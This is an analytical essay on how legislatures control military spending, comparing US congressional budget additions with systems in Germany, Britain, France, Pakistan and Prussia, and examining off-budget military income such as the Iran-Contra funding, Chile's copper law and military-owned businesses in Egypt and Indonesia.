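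The C-17 transport aircraft had even broader support, since Boeing had suppliers in more than 40 states. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said DoD had enough C-17s, but Congress added ten for fiscal 2010 at a cost of $2.5 billion. A DoD study that year found that the planned fleet exceeded its needs. The Air Force has used its C-17s heavily since then. This shows that the aircraft is useful, but not that the Air Force needed the last ten more than other things the money could have bought.

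Congress also funded a second engine for the F-35 fighter for years. Pratt & Whitney made the main engine, while General Electric and Rolls-Royce were developing an alternative. DoD tried to drop the alternative starting with its fiscal 2007 request, and Gates estimated that finishing it would cost another $2.9 billion. Supporters said that competition would lower prices over decades and that a fault in a single engine could ground the whole fleet. Their argument was better than the one for more tanks because it concerned the aircraft's cost and reliability.

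In February 2011 the House voted 233 to 198 to strike $450 million for the second engine, although Speaker John Boehner came from Ohio, where General Electric builds engines. DoD canceled the program two months later. Members from Connecticut, Pratt & Whitney's home state, had been among its firmest opponents, so local interests both opposed and supported the addition. The engine was also subject to a recorded vote, which most additions never face.

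### What studies of district benefits found

Statistical studies support the jobs explanation less than these cases do. *Economic Benefit, Ideology, and Senate Voting on the B-1 Bomber* (Richard Fleisher, 1985) found that senators' political views explained their votes better than the contracts their states stood to gain. Conservatives usually voted for the bomber even if their states had no bomber factory, while liberals from states with one often did not. *Parochialism, Policy, and Constituency Constraints* (James Lindsay, 1990) found a similar result for votes on nuclear weapons.

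Other researchers find a clearer role for local benefits. In *The Reciprocal Relationship between State Defense Interest and Committee Representation in Congress*, Thomas Carsey and Barry Rundquist (1999) found that states with a lot of defense work tend to get members onto the defense committees, which in turn tends to bring those states more defense work. Rebecca Thorpe (2014) argues in *The American Warfare State* that the key factor is how heavily a district depends on defense money. A factory in a rural county with few other employers gives the local member of Congress a much stronger reason to support military spending than the same factory would in a large city.

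The studies of votes also cover public decisions on weapons such as strategic bombers, which a member's views on the Cold War would naturally affect. They leave out small additions, such as $10 million for a new battery, because members do not vote on these separately. Party and ideology give a member little reason to care about the battery, but a company in the district cares a great deal. The jobs explanation therefore probably fits the hundreds of small research additions better than it fits the famous weapons. Taxpayers for Common Sense found numerous members claiming credit for additions likely to benefit their states or campaign contributors. Those examples are suggestive, but members choose which additions to advertise, and researchers cannot compare them with the rest while most sponsors are anonymous.

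### Correcting a service

The best recent case for Congress is the E-7 Wedgetail, a Boeing radar aircraft. It tracks planes and missiles at long range, and its crew directs friendly fighters. The Air Force had planned to buy it to replace the aging E-3, but in 2025 DoD moved to cancel it. An Air Force official said the price of each aircraft had risen from $588 million to $724 million, and DoD doubted that the E-7 could survive near a capable enemy. DoD planned to rely instead on more of the Navy's smaller E-2D Hawkeyes and later on satellites.

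According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress provided about $1.1 billion for the E-7 in fiscal 2026, against a request of $200 million, and gave the E-2D less than DoD wanted. The president signed that act 25 days before the strikes on Iran began, so Congress had disagreed with DoD's plan before any war tested it.

The administration's April request for fiscal 2027 included no money for the E-7. But Military Times reports that the war had exposed a gap satellites could not yet fill, and that DoD changed its mind that spring. On June 17 the White House asked Congress to put $1.55 billion into the program, taking $651 million from the Hawkeye and $899 million from a classified Air Force procurement line. House appropriators agreed to fund the E-7 and accepted the classified cut, but they restored the Hawkeye money (Novelly, 2026, *House, mostly, backs $1.5B White House moves to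 fund E-7 Wedgetail*). By August the Air Force was looking for companies to build training devices for E-7 crews (Singsit, 2026, *US Air Force launches market research for E-7 Wedgetail flight trainers*).

DoD's reversal is good evidence that cancellation in 2025 was premature, because officials rarely like to revive a program they have just argued against. It does not prove that the E-7 is the right aircraft. The seven on contract are all development models, and the war did not lower the price or show that the E-7 could survive against China. A desire to protect jobs could also explain much of what Congress did. Members who wanted to protect factories would have funded the E-7 and then refused to take the money from the Hawkeye, which is what the House committee did. The committee said that the two aircraft complement each other, which may well be true, but it accepted the cut to the one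 program whose purpose the public could not examine.

The Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, is an older and similarly mixed case. In 2012 the Air Force proposed to retire one version of it because the piloted U-2 was cheaper to operate. DoD had certified the year before that the Global Hawk was essential to national security. Congress ordered the Air Force to keep the drones flying through 2014. Early that year DoD proposed retiring the U-2 instead, because the drone's operating costs had fallen. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel called it a close decision.

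With both the Abrams and the E-7, Congress kept an option open long enough for DoD to change its mind. That is useful when a program would be hard to restart and its replacement does not exist yet, but members could make this argument for almost any factory. It was much stronger for the E-7 than for the Abrams, because the Air Force was about to lose a capability, while the Army already had thousands of tanks.

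### Whether additions discipline the military

Additions give Congress some control over how the armed forces change, because the law requires DoD to carry them out. The Air Force, for example, kept developing the E-7 after trying to abandon it. House appropriators also used their support for the aircraft to demand a briefing on how many the service wants, what they will cost and when it will buy them.

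Congressional additions are a poor check on waste. Roll Call points out that Congress has a duty to shape budget requests and not just approve them, but an anonymous addition that receives no debate gets less scrutiny than the request it changes. DoD has to defend its proposals in justification books and hearings, while nobody has to explain why a member's antenna is worth more than the repairs or spare parts cut to fund it.

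Regular additions may also weaken the discipline of a fixed budget total. If the Air Force expects Congress to buy transport planes for the National Guard, it has an incentive to leave them out of its request and ask for something less popular instead. Congress provided about $2.57 billion for C-130J transports in fiscal 2026 against a regular request of $820 million, and Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans list $1.4 billion in the fiscal 2027 draft for eight more for the Guard. These figures do not show that the Air Force deliberately left planes out of its request.

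Still, Congress refuses some of this spending. The Senate draft for fiscal 2027 accepts the Army's cuts to its Black Hawk and Apache helicopters but adds six Chinooks, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators Back Army’s UH-60, AH-64 Cuts*. The House had added money for Black Hawks too. Senate appropriators exercised judgment in treating the helicopters differently, whether or not they chose correctly.

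Congress can direct the military by adding money, but its control of funding restrains the military only if someone has to justify what is given up in exchange. Taxpayers for Common Sense wants sponsors to put their names on additions, estimate the long-term costs, identify the programs they would cut and certify that they have no financial interest. These rules would not have stopped Congress from saving the E-7, since its supporters were happy to argue for it in public. They would make it harder to hide small favors among a thousand budget lines, and would let researchers check how many additions go to programs that support jobs in the sponsors' states or districts.

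## Parliamentary budget control outside the United States

In Britain, only the government can ask the House of Commons to spend money. Members can approve, reduce or reject the request, but they cannot propose money to save a canceled aircraft the way Congress saved the E-7. German legislators can change the defense budget line by line, and a committee must also approve every large weapons contract. For decades, Pakistan's parliament saw only a single figure for all its armed forces.

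### How the systems differ

The weakest legislatures can only accept or reject the budget as a whole. Others can cut spending but not add to it, or can move money around if the total stays the same. Joachim Wehner's *Assessing the Power of the Purse* (2006), which compares 36 countries using a 2003 survey, lists 16 whose legislatures could change the budget freely.

The level of detail in the budget put to a vote also matters, because members can amend only the amounts they see. In recent changes to the German defense budget, the Bundestag budget committee raised a line for aircraft, missiles and related equipment from €776,631,000 to €776,751,000. The Commons, by contrast, votes on a few large totals for the whole defense ministry.

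Rejecting a budget also has more serious consequences in some countries than in others. An American president stays in office if Congress refuses to pass a budget, but a prime minister needs parliament's support to govern. In some parliamentary systems, any change to the draft budget counts by convention as a vote of no confidence. Members of the governing party will therefore usually accept a bad weapons program rather than lose power.

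| Country | Changes members may make | Approval of single contracts | If no budget passes in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Any | No | Most unfunded work stops |
| Germany | Any | Yes, above €25 million | Government may meet existing commitments |
| Britain | Cuts only | No | Commons routinely votes interim money |
| France | Shifts within a policy area, no net increase | No | After 70 days, government may enact its own draft |

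### Wehner's index

Wehner, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, combined six features of a budget system into an index. Each feature scores from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a stronger legislature:

1. **Amendment:** 0 if the legislature can only accept or reject the budget, 10 if it can change anything.
2. **Reversion:** 0 if the government's draft takes effect when no budget passes in time, 10 if spending stops.
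3. **Flexibility:** a third of the points each if the government cannot withhold money, cannot move it between programs without consent, and has no reserve for unforeseen costs.
4. **Time:** 0 if the legislature gets the budget two months or less before the year begins, 10 if it gets more than six.
5. **Committees:** a third of the points each for a budget committee, specialist committees with real authority over departments' budgets, and an audit committee.
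6. **Research:** 0 for no budget analysts of its own, 10 for more than 50.

He added the six scores and rescaled the sum to run from 0 to 100. Germany's scores come to 31.7 out of 60, which gives it 52.8.

| Country | Amendment | Reversion | Flexibility | Time | Committees | Research | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 10 | 6.7 | 10 | 6.7 | 10 | 88.9 |
| Sweden | 10 | 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 65.3 |
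| Germany | 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 5 | 0 | 52.8 |
| Japan | 0 | 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 5 | 52.8 |
| Canada | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 26.4 |
| Britain | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 | 22.2 |
| France | 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 5 | 0 | 19.4 |

The median was 39. Hungary came second with 66.7, far behind the United States, and Ireland and South Africa came last with 16.7.

Adding the scores lets a large research staff make up for weak legal powers, which may be too generous. Wehner therefore also multiplied the sum of the first three scores, which measure legal authority, by the sum of the last three, which measure the capacity to use it. The ranking of countries barely changed.

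Wehner also compared the index scores with whether legislatures usually amended the budget. The 25 that did averaged 44.9, and the 11 that usually passed it unchanged averaged 31.8. Part of this gap arises because the power to amend is one of the index's six components. Sweden's parliament scored third highest but usually approved the budget as presented. A government may draft its budget to suit the legislature, he notes, so a lack of amendments can hide influence. But he doubts that a government would keep doing this for long if members never changed anything.

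Giving the six features equal weight is harder to defend. Wehner's *Legislative institutions and fiscal policy* (2006) tested which legislative institutions affected public spending in 25 rich countries, and only the power to amend had a significant effect. This is indirect evidence, because the study looked at total spending rather than control of an army.

The data behind the 2006 index are now more than two decades old. A later book by Wehner covered all 30 countries then in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, according to the IMF's *Legislatures and the Budget Process* (2010). The 2006 index also covers whole budgets, not military ones, and does not score the approval of contracts, which is the German parliament's most distinctive control over its armed forces.

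### Germany's 25-million-euro rule

The Bundestag's budget committee has approved large defense contracts one by one since the early 1980s. The threshold was then 50 million marks, roughly the €25 million that applies today. A 2026 change to the contract for the armed forces' computer services followed the usual route:

1. Officials negotiated the terms with the supplier, so the committee had a definite price to consider.
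2. The finance ministry sent the committee a restricted paper, which the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 44. Sitzung*, the committee's agenda, lists as 92/2026.
3. A Christian Democrat served as lead rapporteur, the member who examines a proposal for the committee. The other four parties each had a co-rapporteur, so the opposition could see the paper too.
4. The defense committee took up the same paper on July 8, according to the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 31. Sitzung* (2026).
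5. The budget committee approved it that day with 15 other purchases worth more than €9.5 billion in all, as reported in *Haushaltsausschuss billigt Rüstungsprojekte für 9,5 Milliarden*.

Officials can sign a contract only after the committee approves it. They may sign a day later, as with a framework contract for drone interceptors in October 2026, or nearly three weeks later, as with two Patriot air-defense units approved at the same sitting.

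The committee decided 97 such requests in 2024 and 103 in 2025, according to *Germany's Defence Procurement* (2026), a running record by the defense newsletter Großwald. The 2025 requests were worth more than €83.5 billion. The committee had decided 68 in 2026 by November 4, when it approved six more purchases, and expected up to 38 others by the end of the year, CPM Defence Network reported.

Members sometimes refuse to approve a purchase. In April 2026, coalition members stopped an order for 900 diesel tank containers after the price of each rose from about €142,000 to €291,000. They objected that a larger order should have lowered the unit price, according to dpa-AFX's *Ausschuss stoppt Kauf von Dieseltanks*. Großwald reports that the committee later cleared the purchase after a new tender. American appropriators can cut a budget line for containers, but they do not normally vote on a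 supplier's price before DoD signs the contract.

More often the committee attaches conditions. In February it approved attack drones, and its conditions included a €1 billion cap on purchases under a framework that could have reached €4.4 billion, the Stuttgarter Zeitung reported. In July it approved four frigates for €6.3 billion, with quarterly reports, cost controls and a first delivery by December 2029. It reserved a separate vote on four more ships, then approved them on October 8 for €5.6 billion. The first quarterly report had arrived that morning, so members could hardly have learned much from it before the vote.

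The committee's workload also limits scrutiny. On December 17, 2025, it approved 30 projects worth €50 billion, according to Chomsky in *Germany*. *Bundeswehr auf Shoppingtour*, a column in the left-wing newspaper taz, attributed members' later revolt over the containers partly to discontent with that meeting.

Contract approval also comes late. By the time members see a price, officials have chosen the design and spent years on it, and a refusal could leave the forces without a ship. Approving each contract did not keep an earlier frigate program, the F126, from failing. Germany canceled it in June 2026, after spending at least €2 billion, when its expected cost had risen from about €10 billion to nearly €18 billion.

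### Germany's borrowing limits

Until 2022 Germany's constitutional "debt brake", which generally limits the federal structural deficit to 0.35 percent of GDP, made defense compete with other spending. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Bundestag amended the constitution to exempt €100 billion of borrowing for a special military fund from the limit. In March 2025 the outgoing parliament also exempted defense and some related security spending above 1 percent of GDP.

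The legislature still controls the fund that Höller (2026), in *German defense minister sees smooth sailing in parliament*, calls "off-budget". The Bundestag votes on the fund's spending plan along with the defense budget, and the €25 million rule applies to the fund. The committee approved about €4 billion from it for the Arrow missile-defense system, according to the German defense ministry (BMVg).

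For 2027 the German government proposed €109.7 billion in the regular defense budget, up from €82.7 billion, and €29.9 billion from the fund, which is running out. The budget committee met for almost 16 hours in November to finish the federal budget (Fakti.bg, *Germany approves budget with record debt*). It moved money within the defense budget but kept the government's proposed total (Bundestag, *Haushalt 2027*, 2026). The full Bundestag later adopted the federal budget (UA.News, *Bundestag approves Germany’s 2027 budget of €555.9 billion*).

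Because of the exemption from the borrowing limit, extra defense spending no longer requires savings elsewhere, though parliament can still refuse the money. The taz column argued that suppliers now charge the armed forces a premium because they know the money is available. Rising demand across Europe would also push up prices. Without the borrowing limit, cost control depends more on the committee's review of contracts.

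### Whether to raise the threshold

The coalition agreed in 2025 to raise the €25 million threshold. In September 2026 Thomas Röwekamp, the Christian Democrat who chairs the defense committee, proposed abolishing the requests and involving parliament earlier, through a body that would oversee defense planning. According to the reservists' association, the Reservistenverband, its magazine *loyal* asked the parliamentary parties about better control of arms purchases and found their views surprisingly similar.

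The case for a higher threshold is good. Prices have risen a great deal since the 1980s, and €25 million is about 0.04 percent of the more than €60 billion planned for procurement in 2027. The 2025 requests averaged roughly €800 million. With a threshold of €100 million, for example, members would no longer review a €60 million radio purchase but would still review the frigates and the €263 million container order.

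Abolishing the contract vote is riskier. A planning body might have questioned the F126 design while it was still cheap to change, and the contract vote came too late for that. But a planning body would probably not have noticed that a fuel tank had doubled in price, because the increase became clear only when there was a contract to sign. Parliament could have the planning body and keep the contract vote for large purchases.

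### Britain and Chevaline

The British House of Commons has almost no control over individual weapons before the government buys them. It votes on a few separate totals for the defense ministry, including running costs and investment, and the majority party normally passes them as drafted. In 1998–99, a Commons committee described the House's power over spending as close to "a constitutional myth". Wehner records that the government last lost a vote on its spending estimates in 1921, over members' travel expenses.

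Parliament does more to oversee military spending after the money has been spent. The National Audit Office examines the accounts and whether large projects were good value, and the Public Accounts Committee questions officials about what went wrong. This can embarrass a ministry into changing its methods, but only if auditors and members know that a project exists.

In the early 1970s British ministers began Chevaline, a secret program to help the warheads of the country's Polaris missiles get past the defenses around Moscow. Governments of both main parties continued it, and most ministers knew little about it. The money came from broad headings that the Commons approved each year, but MPs did not know enough about the program. In January 1980 Defense Secretary Francis Pym revealed it to the Commons and put its cost at about £1 billion.

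Britain's budget totals were broad enough to absorb the program, so the government did not need a false budget line like those that have hidden CIA money. Ministers had a reason to keep the new warheads' capabilities secret, but it hardly justified hiding the rising cost. In 1982 the Public Accounts Committee criticized the long silence, and the ministry afterwards sent it regular statements on major projects. These reforms helped later audits, but they came after the government had spent most of the program's money.

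The British system has an advantage over the American one. Members of Parliament cannot add a favored supplier's equipment to the budget, so voters know that the government chose every weapon in it. If a bad purchase is discovered, the government is therefore easier to blame.

### France's programming laws

The French parliament debates long-term military plans through a military programming law, which sets goals for the size and equipment of the forces and a path for spending over several years. The law of August 2023 planned for about €413 billion of military needs from 2024 to 2030, with the yearly budget rising to €67.4 billion by 2030. France has since raised its 2030 target. Dietmar Bartsch of Germany's Left party put it at €76.3 billion when he criticized German spending as excessive, according to the Bundestag's *Deutlicher Anstieg bei den Verteidigungsausgaben* (2026).

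Like an American authorization, a programming law provides no money by itself. Parliament still has to pass a budget each year, and governments have spent less than several earlier programming laws planned. The law therefore gives the forces and their suppliers a forecast, and members of parliament a figure against which to judge each annual budget.

The annual budget vote normally gives the French parliament little control over spending. Members may not propose a net increase, but a reform that took full effect in 2006 lets them move money between programs within a policy area such as defense. The government can also pass a budget without a vote unless the National Assembly votes the government out.

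In December 2024 the Assembly brought down Prime Minister Michel Barnier's government after he used this procedure for the social security budget. The state budget was still unfinished, so an emergency law carried the previous year's spending into 2025. The armed forces had to wait for the €3.3 billion increase planned in the programming law until a new government got a budget through in February. Bringing down a government is too imprecise a way to correct a defense budget. In this case, a fight over taxes and social spending delayed a military increase that most deputies supported.

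### Pakistan's single line

For more than 40 years, Pakistan's governments gave parliament the defense budget as a single line. Members could debate whether the total was too high, but they could not see how much went to the navy or to new aircraft. In 2008 a newly elected civilian government provided a short breakdown by service and by broad category of spending, such as pay, operations and equipment.

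Even the total is incomplete, because the government moved military pensions to the civilian side of the budget at the start of the century. For 2025–26, it listed about 742 billion rupees of pensions separately from a defense budget of 2.55 trillion. The forces also have income from their own businesses. Parliament can legally refuse the defense budget, but this power is of little practical use because members cannot tell what a smaller total would cut.

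Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, assesses how well legislatures examine military spending as part of its Government Defence Integrity Index. Assessors check whether the defense budget is detailed and public, whether the legislature has the time and power to review it, and whether its review makes any difference in practice. The edition published in 2021 covered 86 countries and rated 62 percent of them at high to critical risk of defense corruption, with New Zealand scoring best and Sudan worst.

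That headline figure covers personnel, operations and procurement as well as budget scrutiny. The index rates safeguards against corruption, not how much money officials steal. Its separate questions about formal powers and their actual use are more helpful for judging parliaments than the overall grade, since a committee may have the right to see a budget and never ask for it.

### Prussia without a budget

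Prussia's lower house had the right to amend the budget and was willing to use it, but it failed to stop King Wilhelm I from expanding the army. He also wanted three years of service and a smaller role for the militia, which liberals valued as an army of citizens. The house gave him temporary funds in 1860 and 1861, and he used them to create permanent regiments.

In March 1862 the house demanded a more detailed budget, so that ministers could not pay for the regiments with money from other headings. Wilhelm dissolved the house, but voters elected a larger liberal majority. In September the new house removed the money for the reorganization from the budget by 308 votes to 11. Wilhelm considered abdicating, then appointed Otto von Bismarck chief minister.

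The Prussian constitution of 1850 required the king and both houses to agree on a budget every year, but did not say what should happen if they failed. Bismarck argued that the king had to fill this gap because the state could not stop running. Another article helped him more, because it kept existing taxes in force until a new law changed them. For four years, the government collected these taxes and spent the money without a lawful budget. A growing economy increased the revenue, and in 1865 Bismarck's government raised more money by selling its rights in a railway company.

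Prussia defeated Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. Bismarck then asked a newly elected and more conservative house for an indemnity, a law that retroactively approved the government's spending. The house passed it by 230 votes to 75. Bismarck had conceded that the government needed parliament's approval for a budget, but he kept the army he had built without that approval.

Victory explains much of that vote, and a lost war might have forced the king to give way. But victory does not explain why officials kept collecting taxes and soldiers kept obeying the king during the four years before the vote. In Prussia only the permission to spend had expired, whereas the English Parliament of 1689 had arranged for much of the Crown's revenue and the law on mutiny to expire unless it renewed them.

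The liberals' position then weakened further. The new North German Confederation tied army funding to the number of soldiers for several years at a time, and in 1874 the parliament of the German Empire agreed to fix the army's peacetime strength for seven years. Unlike a French programming law, these settlements bound the legislature.

Germany's current constitution closes much of the gap that Bismarck used. If no budget passes in time, the government may maintain existing institutions, meet its legal obligations and continue projects that parliament has already funded. Another article requires the budget to show the size and basic organization of the armed forces. A chancellor without a budget could keep paying existing soldiers but could not lawfully pay for new regiments.

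## Armed forces with money of their own

Off-budget money is any resource that an armed force obtains without a vote of the legislature. Bismarck could ignore the Prussian lower house because taxes kept coming in without its consent. Other armies have drawn part of their income from copper exports, their own factories, or gifts from kings and rich citizens. *Off-Budget Military Expenditure and Revenue* (Hendrickson and Ball, 2002) covers both spending and income outside the budget, but only the income makes a force independent. Secret budgets and Germany's special military fund are not off-budget in this sense, because legislatures vote on both.

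### Why other income weakens a refusal

The case for stopping a military activity by refusing to fund it has three premises:

1. The activity costs money.
2. The force will stop it when it can no longer pay.
3. The force cannot replace the money that the legislature refuses.

Outside income undermines the third premise. Suppose an army's border operation costs $100 million a year and the legislature refuses to fund it. If the army earns $40 million a year from a cement company it owns, it can continue the operation at two-fifths of its size. If it also receives a $60 million gift, it can continue the operation in full. This income may be tiny compared with the defense budget, but commanders can spend all of it on the one activity the legislature opposes.

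A legislature can also try to control the outside income itself, and how it can do so depends on the source.

| Source | What sets the amount | How a legislature can regain control |
|---|---|---|
| Earmarked revenue | A formula in a standing law | Repeal or change the law |
| Military-owned business | Profits, and the officers who distribute them | Take over the firms or claim their profits |
| Foreign or private gifts | The donor | Ban the gifts or require a vote before anyone spends them |
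| Sales of equipment | The available stock and the price | Require the proceeds to go to the treasury |

Governments sometimes seek such income openly. IDA, an American defense research institute, categorized 35 ways for Colombia's defense sector to raise revenue or cut costs, and studied the option of selling equipment. In the United States, the law generally requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury. They then need an appropriation to spend it.

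### The Boland Amendments

In December 1981 the Reagan administration began secretly supporting the contras, armed opponents of Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. Congress responded with a series of funding clauses named after Edward Boland, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee. The table is based on a White House legal memorandum in the Reagan Library's *Iran/Arms Transaction*.

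| In force from | Money allowed for the contras | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| December 1982 | No fixed limit | No CIA or DoD money "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua" or provoking a clash with Honduras |
| December 1983 | $24 million | Limit covers all intelligence agencies |
| October 1984 | None | Same agencies as in 1983 |
| August 1985 | $27 million | Humanitarian aid only, with no role for the CIA or DoD in administering it |
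| December 1985 | $13 million | Communications equipment and intelligence advice |
| October 1986 | $100 million | Military aid allowed again |

The House passed the first Boland amendment 411 to 0, according to the Reagan Library file. Boland had offered it to head off a stricter proposal to bar support for any military activity in or against Nicaragua. His version restricted aid according to its purpose, and the administration said the aid was meant to stop weapons from reaching rebels in El Salvador. The contras wanted to overthrow the Sandinistas, but officials denied that the United States shared that aim.

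In 1983 Congress closed this gap by limiting spending "for the purpose or which would have the effect of supporting, directly or indirectly," military operations in Nicaragua. It also extended the limit beyond the CIA and DoD to "any other agency or entity of the United States involved in intelligence activities." The next year Congress learned that the CIA had helped mine Nicaraguan harbors. The October 1984 amendment kept the same wording and cut the limit to zero.

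That ban worked on the agencies it named. CIA headquarters ordered its field stations to "cease and desist" from supporting the contras. The CIA and DoD also withdrew many of their people from Central America, according to the Office of Independent Counsel's *Iran/contra*, part of prosecutor Lawrence Walsh's final report on the affair.

### How officials replaced the money

By May 1984, Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, had persuaded Saudi Arabia to give the contras $1 million a month, so they did not run out of money. *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the full report of the congressional investigation, quotes McFarlane's testimony that when the ban took effect there "wasn't any need" for funds. The Saudis later doubled their payments and gave $32 million in all.

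The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987) found that foreign governments gave the contras $34 million between June 1984 and early 1986. Private American donors gave another $2.7 million, and some of them got photographs with the president. The foreign gifts alone exceeded the $28 million that Reagan had requested for fiscal 1985, though they arrived over a longer period. The State Department also obtained $10 million from Brunei, but the money went to the wrong Swiss bank account.

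In July 1985 Oliver North, a Marine officer on the National Security Council (NSC) staff, took control of the donated money. He worked through "the Enterprise", a network of companies run by Richard Secord, a retired general, and his business partner Albert Hakim. The network had its own aircraft, airfield, ship and Swiss bank accounts.

The third source was the secret sale of American missiles to Iran, which the administration hoped would free hostages in Lebanon. The Office of Independent Counsel's *The Enterprise and Its Finances* traces $30.3 million that the Enterprise received in 1986 for these weapons and for replacement missiles sold to Israel. The Enterprise returned $12.2 million to the government, spent about $2.1 million on direct expenses, and illegally kept the remaining $16 million or so.

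The Enterprise took in $47.6 million from all its operations and spent $17.6 million on weapons and other expenses for the contras. These figures overlap with the gifts, because the contras used Saudi money to buy weapons from the Enterprise.

The officials who had escaped Congress's control had little control over their own contractors. Secord and Hakim set up a shell company with almost the same name as their Portuguese arms supplier so that the contras would not notice the markups. In 1986 the Enterprise paid $3.1 million for a shipload of arms and received only $1.2 million when the CIA bought it through dealers, but the partners still split more than $861,000 in claimed profits.

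According to the Office of Independent Counsel, North testified that CIA Director William Casey wanted a permanent capacity for such operations that would be "independent of appropriated monies". Casey had died by then and could not confirm or deny it.

### Did the ban cover the White House staff?

Defenders of the operation argued that the ban did not apply to the NSC staff, who normally advise the president. Bretton Sciaroni, the lawyer for a White House intelligence oversight board, made this argument in a secret September 1985 memorandum. He reasoned that the amendment did not name the NSC, that a related law was less restrictive, and that the NSC coordinated operations but did not run them.

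That last claim was false, but Sciaroni had little chance of finding out. The Los Angeles Times' *Attorney Gave North Opinion on Little Data* (1987) reports that he interviewed North for five minutes and accepted his denial, and that officials withheld the documents that would have contradicted it. Representative Henry Hyde, a Republican who defended the opinion, asked why Congress had not simply barred all government funds if that was what it meant.

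Hyde had a point about the drafting, because officials can get around a list of agencies by using one that is not on it. But the amendment also covered any other "entity" involved in intelligence, and a presidential order called the NSC the highest body responsible for foreign intelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Justice Dept. Opinion Appears to Agree With Reagan’s Critics* (1987) reported that in December 1986 a Justice Department official concluded that the NSC "clearly falls within the definition of an intelligence agency" in another law with very similar wording. He was writing about the Iran arms sales, not the Boland Amendment. Sciaroni had also conceded that the ban might apply to North personally because DoD paid his salary.

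A better defense was that the amendment restricted U.S. government funds, which the Saudi money was not. Before the full ban, Attorney General William French Smith had said that other countries could help if they used their own money and the United States did not repay them. Secretary of State George Shultz had warned that asking them might be an "impeachable offense". Smith's reading might cover a gift sent straight to the contras, but it would not cover the missile profits, which belonged to the U.S. government, or the paid time of officials who ran the supply network.

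### What the investigations concluded

The congressional committees called the use of donations and arms profits a flagrant violation of the Appropriations Clause. The Republican minority disagreed. In its report, held by the National Security Archive, it accepted that Reagan and his staff "made mistakes" but rejected the charge of systematic contempt for the law.

Walsh concluded that supporting the contras had violated the Boland Amendment. He found no credible evidence that Reagan had committed a crime, but said the president had encouraged others to break the law by telling his staff to keep the contras together "body and soul". Prosecutors dropped their central conspiracy charge because the administration would not declassify information that North needed for his defense.

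According to the Office of Independent Counsel, juries convicted North and John Poindexter, McFarlane's successor, on charges that included obstructing Congress and destroying records. Appeals courts reversed both convictions because the testimony they had given Congress under immunity might have influenced witnesses. Other participants pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress or to financial crimes, but no one was convicted of breaking the spending ban. President George H. W. Bush pardoned several officials in 1992.

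Congress could have banned the conduct instead of the spending, but White House lawyers thought such a limit on the president would face a strong constitutional challenge. The committees recommended a narrower remedy that would require the president to approve every covert action, regardless of who paid for it. In 1991 Congress wrote a version of this into law and also required outside funding to be reported. Officials can no longer argue that foreign funding exempts a covert action from the approval rules.

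### Chile's copper law

Chile's armed forces received a share of copper revenue under a secret law of 1958. During the military dictatorship of 1973 to 1990, the share became 10 percent of the value of exports by Codelco, the state copper company. Because the share came out of sales instead of profits, the forces received money even when Codelco did badly. The law also guaranteed a minimum, set at $180 million a year in the 1980s and later adjusted for inflation. If the share came to less, the treasury paid the difference.

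At the height of the copper boom, around 2010, Chile's armed forces received more than $1 billion a year from Codelco. This estimate is fairly reliable because Codelco reported its payments. The money helped buy F-16 fighters, Leopard 2 tanks and submarines, but the contracts were secret, so it is much harder to say whether Chile paid a fair price. In 2015 the magazine *The Clinic* revealed that army personnel had used false invoices to steal copper money.

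Supporters said the law gave the forces the steady income that long weapons programs need. But the income rose with the price of copper regardless of the threats Chile faced, and each service normally got a third of it regardless of need. Congress ended the law's secrecy in 2016 and replaced the system in 2019 with a multi-year equipment fund within the national budget. Codelco's payments now go to the treasury and will end in the early 2030s. Chile's legislators could have repealed the formula at any time, but unlike an annual appropriation, it stayed in force until they acted.

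### Egypt's military companies

Egypt's armed forces control businesses that sell cement, pasta, fuel and bottled water, and they manage large public building projects. President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, a former defense minister, said in 2016 that this military economy came to 1.5 to 2 percent of national output, but some outside estimates have reached 40 percent or more. Yezid Sayigh, who wrote the most detailed study, *Owners of the Republic* (2019), doubts the highest figures.

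Part of the disagreement is about what to count. If a military firm buys materials for $90 and sells the cement it makes from them for $100, it adds $10 to national output, but its sales are $100. Analysts also disagree about whether to include projects that officers supervise but private contractors build. Neither the added output nor the sales figure gives the profit available to the armed forces, which a legislature would need to know before refusing them money. Egypt's parliament, like Pakistan's before 2008, gets the military budget as a single figure.

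### Indonesia's attempted takeover

Indonesian officers long defended their businesses by saying that the official budget met only about 30 percent of the military's needs. Human Rights Watch disputed that claim in *Too High a Price* (2006). A 2004 law ordered the government to take over all the military's businesses within five years.

Indonesia's military first reported 219 business entities and later more than 1,500, many of them small cooperatives. According to government figures for 2007, they had gross assets of around $350 million and annual profits of less than $30 million, or about 1 percent of the defense budget. These figures are probably too low because they relied on the military's own reports and left out illegal logging and payments for protection. The mining company Freeport disclosed spending about $5.6 million in 2002 on security provided by Indonesian forces.

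By the 2009 deadline the military had sold some of its most valuable holdings, including its stake in an airline. The president then set up a team to oversee what remained, but let the military keep its cooperatives and foundations, so the takeover largely failed to meet its own goal. The official defense budget grew several times over in the following decade, which weakened the military's excuse for having businesses and made their declared profits less important.

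### The $130 million gift for troop pay

During the October 2025 shutdown, DoD paid troops with research money and also accepted $130 million from an anonymous donor on condition that the money help cover service members' pay and benefits. Fortune (2025) named the reported donor as the billionaire Timothy Mellon, who had given $125 million to a group supporting Trump's 2024 campaign. Trump declined to confirm that Mellon was the donor.

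Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Received $130 Million Anonymous Gift to Pay Troops* (2025) reports that DoD cited its "general gift acceptance authority", and questions whether the plan to pay troops with the gift was legal. DoD's general gift law covers gifts for schools, hospitals, museums, cemeteries and other institutions or organizations under its control. Calling the whole active-duty force such an "organization" would stretch that wording a good deal.

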